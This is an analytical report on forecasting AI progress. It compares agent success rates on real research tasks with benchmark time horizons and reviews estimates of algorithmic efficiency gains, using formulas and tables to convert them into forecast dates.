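Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that some of the rise since March may come from changes in what researchers delegate. Such changes could bias the trend in either direction. Researchers who have learned what agents are good at will give them more suitable tasks, and success rates will rise even if the models stay the same. Researchers who trust agents more may also give them harder tasks, which would hide part of the improvement.

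OpenAI's September charts, which showed an earlier version of the data, had other weaknesses. According to the newsletter The Rundown AI, the charts left out tasks with an uncertain outcome, and people had intervened in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

OpenAI's researchers value the agents highly even though the agents fail at more than half of these longer tasks. In a survey, the median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its staff, to keep frontier coding agents for three months. In another poll, 27 of 28 would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024.

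A simple calculation shows how an unreliable agent can still be worth using. Suppose that a task would take a researcher three hours, that the agent succeeds with probability *p*, and that checking its work takes *c* hours. If the researcher redoes every failed task from scratch,

expected time = c + 3 × (1 − p)

Delegating saves time whenever *c*, the hours spent checking, is less than 3*p*, where *p* is the agent's success rate. The researcher gains if checking takes less than about 83 minutes at a success rate of 46%, or less than 36 minutes at 20%. TechRadar reports that tasks agents appear to have finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of work to correct, so *c* is not always small. A modest rise in *p* or a quicker way of checking can turn a loss of time into a gain, which may partly explain the change between METR's two trials.

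### METR's judgement tasks

OpenAI's data come from real assignments, so the tasks changed from month to month. METR has tried to test the messier parts of research with fixed tasks. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues included some tasks that can't be scored automatically.

In one test, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. METR nevertheless rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, so a design can presumably meet the bar without being one that METR's staff would want to use.

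On another task, scoring philosophical arguments, models did worse than people. METR (2026) had already used a dataset of this kind, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, when it tested Opus 5.5 before release in September. Human raters had scored the arguments, so a model's scores can be compared with theirs.

A result of zero useful designs is hard to interpret without a human comparison. Researchers discard many of their own and their colleagues' ideas, and the maintainers in the SWE-bench study rejected almost a third of the changes their projects had once accepted. The rise from "clearly below" to "borderline above" is probably more informative for a forecaster, but two points on a verbal scale are not enough to estimate a growth rate. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

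### Mathematics

In mathematics, real achievements followed high scores almost immediately. Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a benchmark run by Epoch AI, contains extremely hard problems whose answers a program can check. The best score was about 5% when the tier appeared in July 2025. The Chinese technology site QbitAI reported that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

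In the same month, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort*. The problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, concerns the equations of fluid flow and had been open for roughly nine decades. Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki has described answers to long-standing questions arriving one after another in a single Slack thread. A forecast that research mathematics would lag a year or two behind the benchmark would have been much too late.

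Nobody has published a count of the open problems that models tried and failed to solve, so these successes don't give a success rate comparable to OpenAI's 46%, which is a share of all the tasks in its sample. A low success rate hardly matters for a famous problem, since a model can make many attempts and a program can pick out a correct proof, but an engineer who had to read 100 attempts to find the few good ones would do better to write the code alone.

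A proof can also be correct without being much use to people. The first computer-checked version of the Riemann proof ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify. Thezvi's *AI #196* reports that Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines. The long version was a little like the code that passed its tests but that maintainers would have rejected. But a program could check each shortened version of the proof, so Claude could work on its length without a person judging every attempt.

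### Whether checkable answers explain the difference

Reinforcement learning is easier on tasks whose answers can be checked, and the finished model can test its own work on them and try again. These tasks are also easier to put in a benchmark, so benchmarks overrepresent the work that models do best.

The pattern appears even within software, where subject matter cannot explain it. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that when progress was easy to verify, agents could complete projects that would take experts days or weeks, such as rewriting an existing program, finding security flaws and making code run faster. Agents were much weaker at strategic judgement and at predicting what an opponent would do. Cotra mentions a web browser, a C compiler and a port of a very large game, each of which would take a person weeks or months. For all three, an agent can compare its work against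 existing programs or written standards. She notes that agents did better on these projects than their measured time horizons suggested, so benchmarks can understate ability when the real task is unusually well specified.

Science benchmarks show a similar difference. On OpenAI's FrontierScience test in December 2025, GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the olympiad-style questions and 25% on the open-ended research questions, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Unleashes FrontierScience for AI-Fueled Scientific Reasoning*. The research answers were harder to check, but the questions may also have been more difficult, so the cause of the gap is unclear. Epoch AI warns that the speed-up it found in programming and mathematics may not extend to tasks whose answers are harder to check.

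OpenAI's breakdown by task type does not fit the explanation well. Agents succeeded only 25% of the time on code for running and serving models, which is fairly easy to check because it either works or fails and its speed can be measured. They succeeded 69% of the time on communication, which is harder to check automatically. Part of the reason may be that readers accept a reasonable message more readily than engineers accept code for a system that many people use.

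Several other differences between tests and work could account for the rest. Transformer lists some that METR acknowledged in 2025. Most of METR's tasks don't tightly limit resources, few penalize a single mistake severely, and none require an agent to coordinate or compete with other agents. These differences may explain why agents were more than twice as successful at monitoring training runs as at launching them. A badly launched run wastes scarce computing time, but an agent monitoring a run can usually check it again.

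In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capability. If they are right about the chasm, forecasters who see success in mathematics should expect similar success soon in other checkable work, but much less in open-ended work. METR's results on judgement tasks are consistent with this, though they also show improvement in open-ended work. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that the models' weakness there did not surprise him, and that much more work was needed to understand it.

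Checkability probably explains a good part of the difference in AI performance between mathematics and OpenAI's everyday research. It does not explain why agents do so poorly at some checkable engineering, so a forecaster cannot assume that AI will improve at all checkable work as quickly as it did at mathematics.

### Naam's comparison

Naam has tried to measure the gap by comparing time horizons derived from benchmark scores with those OpenAI and Google report from their own work. He converted each model's ECI score into a time horizon on METR's scale at an 80% success rate. The resulting horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

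Naam gets larger ratios by taking the best model from any company on 1 September instead of matching models. Its estimated 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours is 133 times OpenAI's internal time horizon and 177 times Google's, which implies internal time horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal time horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted.

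OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. METR's logistic curve has two unknowns, the 50% time horizon *h* and the slope β, so success rates at two task lengths determine both. The table below uses 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of OpenAI's two ranges, as typical task lengths.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2-to-4-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4-to-8-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
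| Slope β | 1.0 | 0.66 |
| 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October figure of 16 minutes is close to Naam's 12, and the slow growth at 80% is also consistent with his view. But in the same data, the time horizon at 50% more than doubled in seven months. Agents became much better at long tasks without a similar gain in reliability on short ones. The 80% figures are less trustworthy than the 50% figures because they are extrapolated to tasks of a few minutes from data on tasks of at least two hours.

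Naam's critics object that the ECI might be the wrong index, since converting it into hours adds a step. METR's direct measurements suggest that the choice of index makes only a moderate difference. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take people about a working week. If that is a 50% time horizon of 40 hours, and the slope is about 0.6 as it was for Claude Opus 4.5, the 80% time horizon is about four hours. That is 20 times OpenAI's internal figure, a smaller gap than Naam's factor of 33 but still a large one. Naam's ratio of 133 is more open to criticism, because it compares OpenAI's work with an estimate for the best model from any company.

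The critics also suggest that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies Naam studied. Naam says he used little Anthropic data because the company has not published anything comparable, and he calls on it to do so. The speed-up METR found at Anthropic does not show whether the gap is smaller in the company's everyday work. METR warned that its measure covers tasks that are easy to verify and could exaggerate the real improvement, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The similar results at OpenAI and Google are some evidence that the gap is not limited to one company.

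The most serious objection is that some real assignments may be impossible, perhaps because the instructions are wrong or the necessary data do not exist. METR checks its tasks and has people attempt many of them, so its suite should contain few impossible ones. If 15% of real assignments are impossible, an agent must succeed on 94% of the possible ones (0.80 ÷ 0.85) to succeed on 80% overall. With a slope of 0.6, this alone shortens the 80% time horizon by a factor of ten, but the 50% time horizon by less than half.

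A modest share of impossible tasks could therefore produce much of a 33-fold gap in the 80% time horizon. Naam argues more broadly that benchmarks leave out the messiness of real work because a program has to judge the results. Impossible requests are part of that messiness, but people fail at them too. The fairest comparison would divide the agents' success rate by people's success rate on the same assignments, as METR did with the maintainers. Until someone measures that, the 50% time horizon is safer to compare.

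### What a gap means for dates

A gap in time horizons delays a forecast by less than its size suggests, because time horizons grow exponentially. If time horizons in real work are *k* times shorter than on benchmarks but double equally often,

delay = log₂(k) × doubling time

For k = 33 and METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, the delay is log₂(33) × 3.6, or about 5.04 × 3.6, which is about 18 months. Naam's largest ratio, 177, gives 27 months. Halving k shortens the delay by one doubling time, so each dispute about the exact ratio changes the delay by a few months.

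The calculation changes if real-work time horizons grow more slowly. Let T_b be the doubling time on benchmarks, T_r the doubling time in real work, h_b the current benchmark time horizon and H the time horizon that the forecaster is waiting for. Then

delay = T_r × log₂(k) + (T_r − T_b) × log₂(H ÷ h_b)

The second term is zero when the two grow equally fast. Otherwise it increases with H, so the delay lengthens as the forecaster looks further ahead. The table applies this to tasks that take people a month (167 hours) and a year (2,000 hours). Where k refers to 50% success, the table compares METR's 40 hours with the time horizon calculated from OpenAI's October data.

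| Assumption | k | T_r (months) | Delay for month-long tasks | Delay for year-long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% success, equal growth | 33 | 3.6 | 18 months | 18 months |
| 50% success, equal growth | 18 | 3.6 | 15 months | 15 months |
| 50% success, growth from OpenAI's data | 18 | 5.0 | 24 months | 29 months |
| The same, if 15% of tasks are impossible | 11 | 4.1 | 16 months | 17 months |

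OpenAI's data suggest that growth is slower in real work than on tests, but only slightly at 50% success. The time horizon rose from 51 minutes to 2.2 hours in seven months, doubling about every five months. If 15% of the assignments were impossible in both March and October, the doubling time on the rest was 4.1 months, close to METR's 3.6. At 80% success, the calculated time horizon would take about 19 months to double. That would delay reliable month-long work for many years, but this estimate depends on the least certain part of the curve. Changes in what OpenAI's researchers delegate could also have distorted the result in either direction. The SWE-bench study is also weak evidence of slower growth.

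The lag can also be checked against past time horizons, without assuming a constant doubling time. METR's figures for the best models passed 2.2 hours between o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5 in August 2025, so OpenAI's everyday work in October 2026 was 14 to 18 months behind the benchmark. The March figure of 51 minutes falls between o1, which Lee puts at 40 minutes in December 2024, and o3, so the lag then was 11 to 15 months. It therefore seems to have grown by about three months between March and October, which supports a slowly lengthening lag more than a fixed one.

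This evidence comes from one company and two dates, and covers tasks that somebody could label as successes or failures. METR's judgement tasks have no time horizon yet, so there is no *k* for them. A forecaster who thinks advanced AI depends on choosing good research directions can't use this formula to calculate how long that part will take.

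## Measuring algorithmic progress

Using the formula for effective compute requires a growth rate for algorithmic efficiency, A(t). Estimates range from about 1.6× to 60× a year, and much of the spread arises because researchers measure different things under the same name.

### Comparing compute at a fixed performance

To measure algorithmic progress, a researcher chooses a level of performance, finds how much training compute a model needed to reach it in two different years, and divides the earlier figure by the later one. Suppose that reaching a certain loss took 10²⁴ FLOP in 2022 and 4 × 10²² FLOP in 2024. The saving is 25-fold over two years. Two formulas turn this into a rate:

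yearly factor = saving^(1 ÷ years)

halving time in months = 12 ÷ log₂(yearly factor)

The yearly factor here is 5×, so the compute required halves every 5.2 months. A factor of 3× corresponds to a halving time of 7.6 months, and 10× to 3.6 months.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early estimate from 2020, when Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown retrained popular image-recognition models and compared them with AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012. By 2019, matching AlexNet took 44 times less compute, an improvement of about 1.7× a year. Hernandez and Brown also found that a 2017 English-to-French translation system needed 61 times less compute than one from 2014, or nearly 4× a year. Even these early measurements gave very different rates for different tasks.

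### Adding time to a scaling law

Retraining old models is expensive, so Ho and colleagues worked mainly from published results. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 whose loss was known on Wikipedia articles or on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. They then took the Chinchilla scaling law, left out its constant floor, and let efficiency grow with time:

L = a ÷ N_eff^α + b ÷ D_eff^β

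N_eff = N × e^(r_N × t)

D_eff = D × e^(r_D × t)

N and D are the actual numbers of parameters and training tokens, and *t* is the number of years since a base year. A newer model behaves as if it had more parameters and more data than it has. Because training compute is proportional to N × D, the two rates, r_N and r_D, are added together. If r_N were 0.4 and r_D were 0.7, effective compute would grow by a factor of e^1.1, or about 3, each year with no increase in actual compute.

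Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of this formula, leaving out one model at a time to see how well each version predicted its performance. Their preferred version gives a halving time of about 8 months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. By this estimate, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023. Actual compute grew about a million-fold in the same period, so it contributed slightly under two-thirds of the growth in effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude.

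The estimated saving comes from extending the fitted trend over nine years. No comparison in the dataset shows a gain of even 10,000-fold, because nobody in 2014 trained a model with anything like today's compute. The effects of compute and algorithms are also hard to separate because both grew together. When Ho and colleagues removed the transformers, the central estimate hardly changed, but the interval widened enough to include the possibility of no progress.

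Another problem is that the formula assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. A commenter on an essay by Steven Byrnes points out that Gopher, which DeepMind trained in 2021, used about a tenth of the compute that two model families from 2023 needed to reach the same score on a common-sense test. Comparing these models by release date alone would suggest that algorithms had become less efficient.

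Such differences can bias the estimate in either direction. If the developers with the best methods also have the most compute, a fitted curve will attribute some of the gains from methods to compute. If developers with poor methods compensate with extra compute, the curve will understate the effect of compute and attribute too much progress to time. The economist Parker Whitfill argues that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower, according to a review by Epoch AI. After an update to the data, the same review gives an interval of 1.5× to 64× a year for the 2024 estimate, compared with about 1.8× to 6.3× originally.

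### Using capability scores instead of loss

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues repeated the exercise with the capability score that underlies the ECI. This takes in some of the improvement that happens after pretraining, which loss misses. They assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where *k* is the gain from more compute and *b* is the quality of the methods and data. Models from one family share nearly the same methods, so comparing large and small members of the family gives *k*. With *k* fixed, each model's score and compute give its *b*. The yearly fall in the compute needed is then e^(Δb ÷ k), where Δb is the yearly rise in *b*.

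Ho and colleagues had enough data for only three families, all from Meta, with four models in each. The average *k* was 0.168. Among models that were the best available at release, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year.

| Family used to find *k* | *k* | Yearly fall, most capable models | Yearly fall, most efficient models |
|---|---|---|---|
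| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5× (2–10) | 8× (6–10) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4× (1–10) | 4× (3–6) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× (7–50) | 30× (20–40) |

The last column covers the models with the highest *b* at each date, whether or not they were the most capable, and its central estimate is 9× a year. A very efficient model can fall short of the frontier if its developer had little compute.

The choice of family matters more than anything else in the table. If *k* is low, extra compute adds little capability, so better methods must account for more of the observed improvement, and each point of improvement is equivalent to more compute. Ho and colleagues trust the LLaMA 3.1 figure least, but they had no strong reason to exclude it.

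### Catch-up progress

Catch-up progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to match a capability level that some model has already reached. The most direct way to measure it is to choose a benchmark score, list the models that set a new low for the compute used to reach it, and fit a line to their compute over time.

In 2025, Aaron Scher estimated how quickly the training compute needed to reach a given average score on ten benchmarks had fallen, using models released since early 2023. The median reduction across score levels was 16× a year. An average that gave more weight to the levels with better data was almost 60× a year, which means the compute needed halved every two months. After considering other evidence, Scher's overall estimate was 20× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

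The lines at some levels are based on only two or three models, and a single release can produce an absurd rate. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and matched it with around a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold saving every month would compound to about 240 million-fold a year (5¹²). More likely, xAI had used a lot of compute to make up for less efficient methods. A critic of Scher's analysis suspected that such compute-heavy models were driving the whole result, but when Scher removed Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model, the weighted average fell only from 57× to 44×, and the median stayed at 16×.

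A more serious objection is that test-targeted training and leaked test items may have inflated newer models' scores more than older ones'. Even a small inflation has a large effect on the estimate. With *k* at 0.168, an inflation of 0.1 capability units, which is about what the best models gain in ten weeks, would look like a 1.8-fold reduction in the compute needed (e^(0.1 ÷ 0.168)).

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, is harder to classify. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the ability of a Google language model called BERT with 3% of its training compute. That is a more than 30-fold reduction, but only if the compute used to train BERT is left out. Leaving it out is reasonable for a company that wants to copy an existing ability, since someone else has already trained the larger model. A company trying to build the most capable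 model in the world has no better model to learn from, so it can't save compute this way.

Catch-up may be faster than progress at the frontier for other reasons too. Competitors learn from the first model that a certain ability is possible, and sometimes how its developer achieved it. This saves them resources but doesn't raise the best score anyone can achieve. Scher and his critic disagreed more about the method than about the rate. The critic expected the compute needed to reach a particular score to fall about 13-fold over the following year, and Scher expected it to fall 20-fold.

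### How much came from a few inventions

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the 22,000-fold saving to particular inventions. They began with ablation experiments, which replace one part of a model or its training and measure how much more compute the model then needs to reach the same loss. On a small transformer, they tested the choice of optimiser, how the model represents word order, and several similar components. Most of the newer versions reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

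They also compared their modern transformer with an LSTM, the leading kind of language model before transformers. An LSTM processes text in order and carries forward a compressed memory of it, whereas a transformer can directly access every earlier token. All the changes together saved 7.9×, less than the 21.7× expected if their separate effects had multiplied.

Gundlach and colleagues then added estimates from other research. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, might reduce the compute needed by another factor of 2. Better data might reduce it by a factor of 3, and better ways of splitting text into tokens by a factor of 1.6. The total was about 76×, almost 300 times smaller than 22,000×.

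Their explanation is that some inventions are scale-dependent improvements, which save a larger share of compute in larger training runs. To test this, they trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, up to about 20 million and 29 million parameters. They subtracted an assumed floor of 1.9 from the loss and fitted a curve to each:

LSTM: reducible loss = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Transformer: reducible loss = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

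A transformer's loss falls faster than an LSTM's as compute grows. An LSTM trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP has a reducible loss of about 3.4, and a transformer reaches the same loss with 1.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. The table gives the same comparison for larger runs.

| Compute for the LSTM (FLOP) | Compute for a transformer with the same loss (FLOP) | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 7× |
| 10¹⁸ | 3.9 × 10¹⁶ | 26× |
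| 10²⁰ | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ | 94× |
| 10²² | 2.9 × 10¹⁹ | 340× |

The algorithms are the same in every row, but a researcher would measure a sevenfold improvement from the transformer in a small run and a 340-fold improvement in a very large one.

Changing the balance between model size and data had a similar effect, because the compute wasted by following Kaplan's scaling law grew with the size of the run. Switching to the Chinchilla balance reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 7 at 10²³, according to Gundlach and colleagues' formula. This assumes that developers had been following Kaplan's law, which is unclear for many models. But a transformer with 2017-style components scaled almost as well as a modern one, so the later changes to those components save about the same share of compute in a run of any size.

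For a typical notable model of 2023, trained with about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the estimated total compute saving over an LSTM is 3,360×. The transformer accounts for 352×, the Chinchilla balance for 3.7×, and everything else for 2.6×. The first two, which depend on scale, make up 88% of the gain in orders of magnitude. The total is equivalent to 2.1× a year since 2012 and is 6.5 times smaller than the 2024 estimate. Better data and inventions that the study did not test could explain the difference.

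These totals depend on a long extrapolation. The LSTM experiments stopped near 10¹⁷ FLOP, so every row of the table after the first is a projection, and the 2023 figure is five orders of magnitude beyond the data. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total would be 485× or 35,860× instead of 3,360×, a range that includes the 2024 estimate. The experiments are fairly good evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with scale, but they don't establish how large it is in a frontier training run.

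Other research supports the general pattern. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports a combined compute saving of about 3.5× from three scale-independent changes in a small model, compared with 10× to 50× or more from scale-dependent ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) argues that Gundlach and colleagues understated the effect by assuming a constant 2× saving for mixture-of-experts models. Two other studies found that this saving grows with compute, with 7× at 10²² FLOP in one and 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other.

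### What scale-dependence does to a yearly rate

If most gains are scale-dependent, then part of what researchers measured as algorithmic progress was really growth in compute. If developers had switched from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and invented nothing else, but had made their models larger every year, the models' efficiency relative to an LSTM would still have kept rising. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a series of growing mixture-of-experts transformers gains about 63% a year in efficiency relative to LSTMs, but nothing relative to an ordinary transformer, which they assume is half as efficient at every scale.

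Forethought calculated how much scale affects the measured rate of progress, using figures from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency doubled about every 7 months when training compute grew over time, but only every 13 months when it was held at 10¹⁸ FLOP. The slower rate is still nearly 2× a year, but almost all of it comes from the one-time switch to transformers.

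The 2024 estimate may be less vulnerable to this than it seems. A reader of Byrnes's essay noted that the estimate's data include many transformers of different sizes released after 2018. If newer ones had been no better than older ones trained with the same compute, the fit should have shown no progress. But the newer models also tended to be larger, so the data can't separate the effect of release date from the effect of size very well.

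Scale-dependence also does not explain some recent improvement. Epoch AI observes that models became considerably more capable over about a year in which training compute hardly grew, and thinks better data is a more likely cause.

### Better data

DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2. At 10× a year, it should have been about a million times more efficient, but Epoch AI points out that the two models' designs are not very different. The training data changed more. Developers moved from lightly filtered web pages to carefully selected text, material written by paid experts and text generated by other models. The 2024 method could not distinguish better data from better algorithms, because both reduce the amount of data a model needs.

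In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested the effects of data and training recipes separately. They took a published training recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on different combinations, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP for each model. Losses on different datasets are not comparable, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and better recipes by a factor of 3.7, or about 1.5× and 1.2× a year.

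Much of this may not carry over to large models. A small model can't absorb much, so it benefits from training on only the best text. A large model can learn from more text, and strict filtering would mean training it on the same text many times. Forethought cites research suggesting that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. If so, filtering saves less as models get larger, while the transformer saves more, and a small experiment will overstate what filtering saves at the frontier. Patel and Han also think the main value of better recipes was to make very large training runs possible by preventing them from becoming unstable or too slow, a benefit their experiment could not measure.

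The results also depend on the choice of test. The Pile, a 2020 dataset that includes computer code, patents and scientific papers, did much worse than its 2019 predecessor. The benchmarks mostly consisted of questions in ordinary English, so the Pile's greater variety helped little. Coding benchmarks might have given a different result. Patel and Han also left out expert-written and model-generated data, which companies now spend heavily on.

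### Later training and longer answers

Most estimates cover pretraining only, or include later training without counting all of its compute. Epoch AI's review lists compute savings of 5× to 30× for individual techniques applied after pretraining. Early reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, improved on some science and mathematics benchmarks by as much as they would have with about 10 times more pretraining compute.

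Reasoning models do more computation each time they answer, and training compute doesn't include that. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B beat the much larger Qwen2.5-72B seven and a half months after that model's release, with about a tenth of the training compute. But it was more expensive to use, because it cost about as much per token and wrote many more tokens. The tenfold saving matters to someone worried that a small group might train a dangerous model, but an estimate of the cost of doing office work with AI would also have to include the higher running cost.

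Epoch AI's best guess, which includes gains from training after pretraining, is that the compute required falls by about 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. This is a judgement based on all the evidence, because developers publish too little about this later training for anyone to measure its trend directly. The usual figure of about 3× a year is probably too low for forecasts based on benchmark scores, because it measures only how quickly pretraining improved at predicting text.

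### Whether yearly gains multiply

A 3× yearly saving in compute amounts to 27× over three years only if each year's improvements still work alongside the next year's. Vladimir Nesov argues that they often don't. An old improvement helps the best future models only if it can be used in them and helps with whatever then counts as good performance. An improvement that fails either condition can still let a small modern model match an old one using far less compute.

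Suppose that researchers halve the compute needed for LSTMs in the first year, replace LSTMs with transformers in the second, and halve the compute needed for a kind of reasoning training in the third. Each change saves compute, but the first saving is lost when LSTMs are replaced, and the third applies only to models with reasoning training, so the product of the three savings doesn't describe any actual model. Nesov would prefer to compare old and new methods directly, in the same setting and on a measure that matters now.

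Gundlach and colleagues found a combined saving of 7.9× instead of 21.7×, which supports him, as do Patel and Han's results. Patel and Han's gains from data and recipes would multiply to 44×, but going from the 2019 combination to the 2025 one saved only about 15×, or 1.57× a year. However, a few directly comparable models in the 2024 paper's appendix suggest that gains can compound for about three years. Together, these results make it risky to extend a yearly rate over a decade, but less so over two or three years.

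### Byrnes's breakdown

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, thinks the exponential rates usually given for algorithmic progress combine several unrelated kinds of improvement. Byrnes, a researcher interested in how quickly AI might improve after a future change of method, says he has no experience training language models. He divides progress into five kinds.

| Kind of improvement | Examples | Byrnes's view of its size |
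|---|---|---|
| Core learning algorithm | Optimisers, mixture of experts | Probably under 10× since 2018, apart from the transformer and Chinchilla balancing |
| Longer inputs | Forms of attention that need less memory | Very important, but hard to quantify |
| Tuning for particular hardware | Faster code, lower-precision arithmetic | Perhaps 3× to 20× on a fixed set-up, with a ceiling |
| Data | Expert-written text, distillation, filtering | Important, but hard to quantify |
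| New abilities and uses | Reasoning training, images, tools | Not really a matter of efficiency |

An improvement of less than 10× since 2018 is about 30% a year. Byrnes therefore rejects the suggestion by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that algorithms improve by about 4× a year, which would be a 16,000-fold saving over seven years. He suspects that some of it is double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips and the share of their capacity that it can use drops from 60% to 40%, because the chips spend longer waiting for one another. If its engineers then bring the share back to 60%, they have made their code 1.5 times faster, but anyone who has already counted the new chips at 60% would be counting the same gain twice.

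One of Byrnes's critics gives figures that support this part of the argument. In published training runs since 2019, the fraction used has stayed between about 30% and 55%, with no steep upward trend. But the same critic objects that Gundlach and colleagues, on whom Byrnes relies, tested only a few of the many techniques that recent models use. One technique they didn't test, a new optimiser called Muon, might by itself roughly halve the compute needed. Gundlach replied that their paper covers only the period up to 2023.

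Reasoning training lets a small model match the benchmark scores of a larger model without such training. It therefore counts as an efficiency gain when progress is measured by benchmark scores, but not when it is measured by loss.

As a check, Byrnes considers nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat costs $73, a 600-fold fall in seven years. He suggests that cheaper hardware might account for 6× of this, better learning algorithms for 5×, tuning for 2.5× and better data for 8×. Only the algorithms and the data reduce the number of operations, together by 40×, or 1.7× a year. The split is a guess, and GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, but the example shows how training costs can halve every nine months while algorithmic progress is much slower.

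### Choosing a rate

The right rate depends on what the forecaster wants to predict and whether training compute will keep growing.

| Forecasting question | Suitable yearly rate |
|---|---|
| How soon can others train a model as good as today's best? | Catch-up progress: roughly 10× to 20×, possibly as low as 2× or as high as 200× |
| How much will the best models' benchmark scores rise if training compute keeps growing? | Progress at the frontier, including later training: about 6× to 10×, with a range of 2× to 50× |
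| How far will pretraining loss fall if training compute keeps growing? | Pretraining progress: about 2× to 3× |
| How quickly will pretraining improve if training compute stops growing? | Progress at fixed compute: under 2×, and perhaps only 1.3× without better data |

For the last question, it would be a mistake to hold C constant in the effective-compute formula and let A grow as before, because some of A's past growth came from running the same algorithms with more compute, and that part would stop too. Nobody has measured how much of the progress in later training depends on scale. Forethought thinks reasoning training probably depends on it to some extent, since a model has to succeed at a task occasionally before it can learn from its successes.

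Applying the catch-up rate of 60× a year to the frontier would also be a mistake, judging by the capability scores. With *k* at 0.168, 5× annual growth in training compute adds 0.27 units of capability a year. 60× annual algorithmic progress would add another 0.69, for a total of 0.96. The best models gained 0.55 units a year over the whole period and 0.69 after April 2024. Subtracting the 0.27 from compute leaves 0.28 and 0.42 units a year, which correspond to algorithmic progress of about 5× a year over the whole period and 12× a year since April 2024.

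These two figures are close to Ho and colleagues' 6× and Epoch AI's 10×, but they depend heavily on *k*. With the LLaMA 3.1 value of 0.12, the rate since April 2024 would be about 60×. To narrow the range, researchers would need more families of models that differ only in size, trained with far more compute than academic experiments use.

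## How algorithmic progress moves the forecast date

The waiting-time formula converts a forecaster's chosen rate of algorithmic progress into a date. It divides the gap between today's effective compute and the amount advanced AI needs by the combined yearly growth of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, all measured in orders of magnitude.

The table shows how many years it takes to close gaps of 100,000× and 1 trillion× if training compute grows 5× a year.

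| Yearly algorithmic gain | Gap of 100,000 | Gap of a trillion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2 | 17.2 |
| 2× | 5.0 | 12.0 |
| 3× | 4.3 | 10.2 |
| 6× | 3.4 | 8.1 |
| 10× | 2.9 | 7.1 |

With a gap of 100,000, going from no algorithmic progress to 2× a year moves the forecast date more than two years earlier, while going from 3× to 6× moves it less than one year earlier. Ignoring algorithmic progress is therefore a bigger mistake than choosing the wrong rate within the usual range. But the error from a wrong rate is proportional to the number of orders of magnitude still to cover. Choosing 2× when the true rate is 6× makes the forecast 1.6 years too late with a gap of 100,000, and almost four years too late with a gap of a trillion.

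The size of the gap is an input to the formula, and benchmark scores are only one way to estimate it. Two well-known forecasts calculated the required compute without benchmarks.

### Requirements taken from biology

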